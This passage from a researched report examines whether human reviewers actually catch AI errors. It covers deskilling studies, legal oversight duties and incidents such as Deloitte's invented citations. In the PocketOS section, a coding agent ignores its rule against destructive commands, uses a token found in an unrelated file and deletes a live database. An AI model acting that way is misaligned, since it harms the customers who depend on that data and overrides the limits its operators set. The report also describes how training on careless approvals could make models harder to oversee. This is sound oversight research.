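The direction of the main effects seems to carry over fairly well from experiments to work. Wrong advice misleads professionals as well as students and online workers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which mammogram readers were correct about 80% of the time when a supposed AI system gave correct advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones. Over-reliance also appears when errors are rare. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searched mammograms for rare cancers using software that marked suspicious areas, and they missed many cancers when the software marked the wrong place or nothing.

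It is less clear whether the best design in an experiment will also be the best at work. It may be, because being watched or having nothing at stake affects people under every design. But results for the same design can differ between studies. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien-medicine puzzles, answering first reduced over-reliance. Turchi and colleagues tested an interface that required dental specialists to make their own diagnosis first, also to reduce over-reliance, and found that they gave slightly more weight to the AI's advice. With only ten participants, that may be chance.

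A ranking of designs can also change just because errors are rarer at work than in the experiment. In the study of rare cancers, people missed 26% of cancers when the software's marks appeared automatically and 32% when they chose whether to see them. But automatic marks also led to more false alarms (30%, compared with 17%). Suppose these rates stayed the same however common cancer was, and missing a cancer were ten times as bad as a false alarm. Among 10,000 women, half of them with cancer, automatic marks would find 300 more cancers and cause 650 more false alarms, so they would be better. If only 20 of the women had cancer, automatic marks would find about one more cancer and cause about 1,300 more false alarms, so it would be better to let people choose whether to see the marks.

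The share of errors that reviewers catch carries over least well from experiments to work, since it varies widely even between experiments. The experts in *EduPanel* detected 29% of the smaller planted errors and 55% of the largest. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and found that AI's influence on decision quality varied considerably between medical fields. An insurer therefore has little basis for assuming that its own reviewers would catch errors at any of these rates.

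The insurer could instead measure its handlers' catch rate by slipping sentinel tasks (files with planted errors) into the normal queue, much as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes. The planted errors have to be rare, or they will make handlers more alert than usual. At one planted error per 500 files, ten handlers who each review 40 files a day would take about three months to review 50 of them. The insurer would then know the catch rate to within about 14 percentage points.

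## How delegating work erodes the skill to check it

Handlers who check claims instead of deciding them may get worse at recognising a wrong decision, so an insurer that has measured their catch rate will need to measure it again. To catch an error, a handler has to look closely at the file and recognise that something is wrong. If handlers look closely at 80% of the errors and recognise three quarters of those, they catch 60%. Better pay or more time can raise the share they examine closely. But if they come to recognise only half of the errors they examine, their catch rate can't exceed 50%, even if they examine every one.

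Delegating work to AI can make claims handlers worse at recognising mistakes in three ways. Experienced handlers may lose skills they no longer practise, probably over months or years. New handlers who start with the AI may never learn to decide a claim themselves, which does little harm until the experienced staff leave. Even a skilled handler may know too little about a particular claim to check it because the AI did the work, and this can happen within an afternoon.

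### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

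A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come and had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates were partly due to luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, called possible differences between the two groups of patients a major concern.

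One result suggests that the later patients did differ from the earlier ones. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found without AI a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. A comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI would have helped to show which explanation was right.

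Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which is closer to complacency.

Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found more while using AI, but afterwards were not clearly better or worse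 than at the start. The result for experienced doctors is still compatible with a true fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that detection without AI did not decline over three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half its endoscopy rooms. Doctors may improve over such a long period anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. An overall detection rate can also hide a change in which growths doctors find. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, pointed out that doctors found invasive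 cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The idea that experienced professionals lose skill by using AI is therefore plausible but poorly established.

### Learning to program with AI

There is better evidence about people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly give AI to some of them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, all of which help a person check AI-written code.

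Engineers with the assistant scored 17% lower on the quiz than those without it. This is presumably a gap in percentage points, since The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives the averages as around 50% and 65%. The engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without it learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

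Engineers' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Those who delegated all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Those who had the assistant write code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. But Shen and Tamkin sorted only 26 people into six patterns of use, about four per pattern. The engineers also chose their own approach, so better learners may simply have asked more questions.

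Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether Shen and Tamkin's paper proves that AI makes people slower and less able, as some readers concluded. The engineers in the study were new to one library but not to programming, and over half had been coding for at least seven years. Shen and Tamkin also told them to work as fast as they could, and didn't test whether they would catch errors in an AI's work. The AI assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already old. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about coding agents, finding that they improved productivity but harmed understanding.

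Using AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI in a learning session did better on a test where AI was forbidden. A session without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the test's rules, more of them in the AI group. Without these students, the gain from AI access was between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified the rule-breakers.

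*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares such experiments and finds a pattern that may explain their conflicting results. The students who gained most had used AI to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they had to work without it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help made people perform worse when they later worked without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. People again chose how to use the AI, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it is right, workplaces are a poor setting for learning with AI, because employers mostly provide it to get work finished.

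The 2026 field data are weaker. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed 13 people about junior developers' work with AI, and most described their learning as shallower. In 12 of the interviews, juniors no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to implement something, but they still asked about business rules and design decisions. Those conversations may preserve much of what a reviewer needs to know. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that cohorts practised differently, which is consistent with AI use, but it could not establish that AI was the cause.

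In medicine, the people with the most to learn may also delegate the most to AI. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise*. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert from the AI, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using it.

### Losing track of the job

A skilled reviewer can still know too little about the job they are checking. Human factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is going on. Suppose an AI agent has spent three weeks on a house-fire claim, during which it negotiated with a builder, left the garage out of the estimate and applied a policy clause that changed in March. A handler who had done that work would remember why the garage was missing, but one who opens the file only to approve the payment may not realise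 there was a garage.

A checker can regain this knowledge within an hour if the file records what the agent did and why, whereas a faded skill takes longer to rebuild. But rereading the file takes time. If a check takes 30 minutes instead of ten, it costs €15 instead of €5 and breaks even at an error rate of 1.25% instead of 0.42%. The insurer then has a reason to stop checking sooner.

Much of the evidence on AI agents comes from people's own accounts. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person would start an agent, do something else and look only at the finished result. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Both people resemble Bainbridge's operators, who lacked an up-to-date understanding of the plant, but we can't tell from their accounts how many errors people miss as a result.

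### Careless approvals as training data

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine these losses into a single argument, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who spends the day approving an agent's work gets less practice at doing it, loses track of what the agent is doing and begins to approve whatever looks plausible. Developers may then use those approvals to train the next version or to judge how well it works. Training could come to favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easy to approve and hard to scrutinise. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop, and the evidence for its steps varies:

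| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People learn less when AI does the work | Measured in short experiments, with some opposite results |
| Experienced people lose skill | One field study of AI with a disputed cause; otherwise inferred from earlier automation |
| Overseers lose track of the job | Studied in earlier automation; for agents, mostly people's own accounts |
| Overseers approve bad outputs | Measured with planted errors |
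| Careless approvals make later versions harder to check | Inferred |

Training on approvals could lower q even if reviewers stayed as careful as before. Suppose the insurer's system makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims, and handlers catch 30 of them. The developer retrains the system on the handlers' decisions, which halves the number of errors of the kinds they catch but leaves the other 20. The new version makes 35 errors, of which handlers catch 15. The AI error rate has fallen from 5% to 3.5%, and the catch rate from 60% to 43%. Handlers now correct half as many decisions, so the system appears twice as accurate, but 20 claimants in every 1,000 still receive a wrong decision.

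In this example, claimants are no worse off than before. The loop would harm them only if training produced more of the errors that handlers miss. Mitchell and colleagues infer that this could happen, based partly on research finding that people prefer chatbots that agree with them. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models, and argue that this makes human correction less reliable. But using AI feedback would also keep some careless human approvals out of the training data.

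### Which skills reviewers still need

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions suggests that people can direct a coding agent without being programmers. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations ended in verified success, compared with 29% of those by everyone else. Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Across all sessions with a clear goal, novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. An accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce may therefore get good results without knowing Python.

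Directing an agent is different from catching its mistakes, however. Anthropic used a model to judge success from transcripts, with passing tests as evidence, so work with a defect that the tests missed could have counted as a success. In Dissanayake's programming experiment, where people had to find such defects, self-rated Python proficiency had a moderate correlation with success (0.34), but experience with AI agents did not predict it. The experiment had only 36 participants.

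The same experiment also supports the idea that checking is a separate skill. Participants caught far more defects once they had learned how their first three solutions had performed, though their knowledge of Python can hardly have changed. People may therefore learn to check quite quickly if they find out what they missed. They rarely get this feedback in ordinary use of an agent, which could explain why experience with agents made no difference. The lack of feedback also weakens the objection, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because people can adapt only if they discover their mistakes.

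*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers. Part of its evidence is the agents' progress on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems. Early systems solved under 2% of the problems, and the best agents solved more than 70% by late 2025. This progress is a good reason to expect lower error rates, and so to drop some human checks. It is weaker evidence that agents will find the remaining errors, because solving a problem is a different task from finding what is wrong with a plausible solution.

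### Measuring work without AI

An insurer can check whether its claims handlers are losing skill by having them decide some claims without AI. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes regular practice of this kind, similar to pilots flying without autopilot. Handlers' results with AI are a poor guide to their skill without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's performance on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they later did on their own. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, although people who ask for help may be slower to begin with.

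The insurer could hide the AI's recommendation on a random sample of claims and compare the handlers' decisions with a thorough audit. It should start auditing a sample before it introduces the AI, and then introduce the AI in one office at a time, so that the offices still waiting provide the comparison that the Polish study lacked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, it would need about 1,100 claims from before the AI's introduction and another 1,100 from after. Ten handlers who each decided two sampled claims a day would take 11 weeks to complete each set. The insurer could also compare recruits who have always worked with AI with earlier recruits at the same length of service.

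Planting errors in the AI's work would help to explain a decline in claims handlers' performance. If handlers still decide claims well without AI but catch fewer planted errors, they are probably paying less attention or losing track of the files. Asking them a few questions before they approve a claim, such as which documents are missing, could help to show which. If handlers get worse at both tasks even with plenty of time, they are more likely to be losing skill.

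Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure can become a target. The insurer could reduce both problems by reporting results for whole teams, since a team's catch rate determines how many errors reach claimants.

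## Failures under nominal review and the legal duty to oversee

A team whose attention or skill has faded can keep approving files for years, because the records look the same whether or not anyone read the file. An organisation may not discover that its review has become nominal until something goes badly wrong.

### How a check survives on paper

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how organisations come to accept departures from their own standards, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. The design of the space shuttle's booster rockets did not allow for hot gas damaging their seals, but this had happened on several flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor treated that much damage as acceptable and judged the next flight against it. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven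 astronauts died. The people Vaughan studied mostly followed procedure and wrote down their reasons, so only some of what happened could be called taking shortcuts.

In the week after a storm, a claims handler might start approving files without opening the plumbers' reports. Suppose the AI is wrong on one claim in 500, and reading the report would expose half of those errors. Over a month of 800 files, skipping the reports lets through fewer than one extra error on average. If one affected claimant in ten complains, there is a 92% chance that the handler hears about none of these extra errors. A month without complaints looks like evidence that reading the reports was unnecessary, so the handler has little reason to start again.

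With a better AI, handlers go longer without hearing a complaint. Over a year of 10,000 files, the same handler has a 37% chance of hearing none. If the AI made a tenth as many errors, that chance would be 90%.

Reading the reports may not be worth the time, but an insurer that drops the step openly can tell everyone who depends on it. If handlers drop it quietly, the fraud team may sample fewer files and a manager may raise the system's payment limit, because both wrongly assume that someone still reads the reports.

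The handler's name is still on the file, so the handler is the obvious person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

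The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found that a login credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

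Several safeguards should have prevented this or limited the damage. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced this rule. Crane concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

Human approval is harder to assess because Crane does not mention whether the agent had to ask before running commands, though Cursor's published advice emphasises human approval for privileged operations. If it did ask, the approver would have seen a command to delete a volume with a long identification number, and nothing to show whether the volume held test data or customers' bookings. The word "delete" might have stopped an attentive approver, but someone who had already approved dozens of harmless commands could easily have missed it.

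Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it gave access to everything else. He wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token to one kind of operation. Abdelwahab replied in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed, at least for limiting access to one project, but conceded that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that the token had far more access than its job required.

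Railway also had a safeguard that would have been enough by itself. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent sent its command directly to Railway's servers, and deletions requested that way took effect immediately.

The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old, and on Saturday morning rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. It keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

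Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that critics online blamed Crane instead. The critics have a point, since PocketOS kept a powerful token where an agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere. But only Railway could have added the missing delay. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model asked why it broke a rule will usually give a plausible answer, whether or not it is accurate.

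A person watching the agent could hardly have intervened within nine seconds. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that agents need more than a human in the loop, and they divide oversight into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering. Monitoring helps with an action this fast only if something slows the action down first. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, which gives people time to notice a mistake without having to approve every command.

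### Deloitte's invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the computer system it uses to penalise unemployed people who miss their obligations. The report cost A$440,000. According to the Australian Financial Review story *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), it contained dozens of incorrect citations, including works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court case.

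Deloitte's own review should have caught these errors before the client saw them, but staff skipped at least part of it. In a letter of apology that October, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes".

Deloitte also broke its own rule on telling clients about its use of AI. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code. According to a letter from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), Deloitte had also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case. Because Deloitte had not disclosed this use, the department had no particular reason to suspect invented sources when the draft arrived. Deloitte acknowledged that these tools had probably contributed to the errors.

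Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that it did check the references. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues". Nine concerned broken web links, most of them caused by a stray space in the address, and three concerned page numbers. The official had evidently gone through the footnotes with some care, but the invented books and articles that later made the news had no links in their footnotes, so testing links could not expose them.

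The successful check came from an outsider, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, who alerted the media (Fortune, 2025). On 22 August a journalist asked the department about several of the sources, including two books whose supposed author had confirmed she never wrote them. Deloitte replied the same day that the errors affected only the footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation that the report attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, which has no such paragraphs. Deloitte eventually had to correct its summary of that case in the body of the report.

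The department then looked up the references one by one. Next to one article, the checker wrote "This report does not exist". Checking this way is slow but needs little expertise, and anyone could have done it before publication. It still wasn't perfect, as the checker marked one article as accurate in one footnote and as needing review in another. Finding a source also doesn't show that it supports the claim. The journalist had said that one real article, cited under a false title, seemed to argue against the recommendation that relied on it, although Deloitte called this reading misguided.

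Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. It replaced six references to a non-existent book with a single real chapter that the supposed author had co-written. The findings may well be sound, since the review also drew on interviews and internal documents. But if they stayed the same when the sources changed, they did not depend on the original citations.

Deloitte repaid A$97,587, the final instalment of its fee. The partner responsible for the report was leaving by December. The head of the department told senators she believed the firm had disciplined staff for failing to vet the AI's output. Senator Barbara Pocock objected that "removing one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture.

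The finance department asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors had not gone undetected in its other work. The answer would help show whether this was normalisation of deviance, which requires a history of shortcuts taken without incident. The public record for both Deloitte and PocketOS mainly covers the failure itself, so it can show which checks failed but not how long people had relied on them.

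### Override rates in Poland and Catalonia

Public authorities sometimes publish how often their staff overrule an automated system, and the figures can be very low. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that officials disagreed with it 3.2% of the time.

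Critics cite both figures as proof that the human check was nominal. They can prove it only together with the tool's error rate. Staff can't have corrected more errors than the total number of results they changed, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. Here is what that means for some hypothetical error rates:

| Tool's error rate | Highest possible catch rate, Poland | Highest possible catch rate, Catalonia |
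|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 100% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 32% |
| 30% | 1.9% | 11% |

If the Polish system put 10% of people in the wrong profile, clerks left at least 94% of those errors uncorrected, and it would be fair to call their review nominal. If it put only 1% in the wrong profile, clerks might have corrected more than half of the errors. Both estimates assume that clerks changed only wrong profiles. If they also changed some correct ones, as reviewers usually do, they caught fewer errors than these figures suggest.

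Researchers also found that clerks in Poland lacked time, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and saw the computer's result as objective. These are good reasons to think that review was weak and that clerks let errors through, though they don't show how many.

Errors by these tools are also hard to define. If RisCanvi rates a prisoner as high-risk and the prisoner never reoffends, the rating was not necessarily wrong, because most people with a 30% risk of reoffending will not reoffend. An auditor can test whether prisoners with the same rating reoffend about as often as expected, but can't easily tell which individual ratings an official should have changed. Staff can also influence a result without affecting the override rate, because they help supply the information the tool uses. An official who disagrees with a likely result might answer a question differently when the right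 answer is unclear.

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones. Staff evidently used their own judgement as well as the score, which their overall rate of agreement with it could not have shown. They could also see information about the family that did not depend on the score, so the result may not apply to reviewers who see only a recommendation.

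### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law increasingly requires someone to oversee automated decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. (Household insurance claims are not on the list, so the claims desk in the earlier examples would probably fall outside it.)

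The article first places a duty on the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
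- stop the system safely.

The organisation that uses the system must, under Article 26, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Most of these conditions match what an overseer needs in practice.

Awareness of over-reliance is the weakest item on Article 14's list. The students in Skitka's study knew their automated aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and document everything without finding out whether they catch errors.

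None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's announcement *Artificial Intelligence*. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). That law, *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and procedures for assessing systems.

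### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers a wider range of decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions are exempt if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented to them. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

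Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign each decision. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it.

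Courts have also examined how decisions are made in practice, beyond the formal procedure. In 2023, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to banks. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. A company may therefore still be subject to the rule on automated decisions when another company's employee makes the final decision.

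The test of "real influence" has the same problem as the override rate. A conscientious reviewer of a nearly perfect system would hardly ever change a result, and could look like a rubber stamp in the records. Time per decision helps in extreme cases, such as Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds. In less obvious cases, an organisation would need evidence that its reviewers change wrong results, which it can get by planting errors.

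The GDPR can also encourage the nominal review it is meant to prevent. An insurer that openly automates a decision must qualify for an exception and handle requests for human intervention. One that keeps a reviewer can claim that Article 22 does not apply, and may face no consequences unless a claimant sues or a regulator investigates. Where the AI is so accurate that checking its decisions costs more than it saves, open automation with a good appeals process might serve claimants better than a reviewer who approves everything.

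### California's rule on medical denials

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes with some scepticism that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for government use of AI in the United States. For private health insurers, California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, already prohibits letting an AI system deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision.

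The law also specifies what the reviewer must consider, including the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. This makes it easier to enforce than a general duty to involve a person. An insurer whose records showed reviews as short as Cigna's 1.2 seconds would struggle to claim it had complied. A doctor who spent four minutes on a file might comply and still miss an error, because the law, like Article 14, does not require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch errors.

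SB 1120 lets insurers use AI to approve treatment without a doctor's review, but keeps the human check on denials. Insurers have less financial reason to pay for checking denials than for checking approvals, because a wrong denial harms the patient, whereas a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that legal duties to oversee algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world and compared their demands with research on what people can do. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight required. People over-rely on wrong advice, reject correct advice, and do not reliably improve when policies tell them to use their own judgement.

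Green also argues that an ineffective oversight duty may be worse than none. It lets an agency adopt a flawed or controversial system by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. The promise makes the system look safe, and when the system fails, the agency and the developer can blame the human reviewer. Without the promise, the agency might have had to prove that the system was accurate or give it up.

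He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and supply evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review that justification. The proposal would require a test of whether reviewers catch errors, which Article 14 does not.

One reply to Green is that catching errors is only one purpose of an oversight duty. The duty also gives someone the power to stop the system and makes them answerable for what it does. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several roles a person can play in an automated process, including justifying decisions, bearing liability and treating those affected with dignity. A claimant who has lost their home may reasonably want a person to explain the refusal, even if that person is no better than the AI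 at judging the claim. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* criticises the AI Act's assumptions about human judgement and institutional responsibility, but still treats human oversight as a necessary safeguard.

The reply is much more convincing for some overseers than for others. A senior manager who sees monthly error rates and can switch the system off does not need to spot mistakes in individual files, so the finding that reviewers miss many errors is only weak evidence against giving that manager a duty. A handler with 400 files a day cannot stop the system or check it properly, so making that handler answerable adds someone to blame but does little to help claimants.

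Deloitte had a named partner and a formal review process, but neither kept invented sources out of the report. That failure gives some support to Green's argument. The later correction gives some support to the reply, because the firm was answerable for its work and the department could therefore demand a corrected version and a refund. It got both within about three months of the first complaint, though the correction still depended on an outside academic reading the footnotes.

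## Which forms of review still catch errors

Before deciding how to check an AI system's work, an organisation needs to know whether a human check improves the result at all. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people without AI.

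People and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments with the same design, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone managed 55%, and the two together reached 69%. In identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI, which would mean that reviewers will add less as AI improves.

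Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the ones from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read them. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the older figure, so it doesn't show that the shortfall has grown.

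Both averages mainly describe one arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's output and then makes the final decision. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis worked this way, and only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than others, though other features of those experiments may explain this. The averages are therefore good evidence against routinely having a person review the output of a better AI, but weak evidence about other designs.

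### Where people are right and the AI is wrong

People can improve on a stronger AI if their mistakes differ from the AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people who voted on each answer were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

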